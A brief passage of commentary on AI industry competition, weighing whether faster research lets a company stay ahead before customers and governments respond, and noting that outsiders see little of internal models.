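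Which account is closer to the truth depends a good deal on whether faster research lets a company stay ahead for longer than customers and governments take to respond. Leads among public models still last months. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the same is true of internal models, because the companies publish too little about them.
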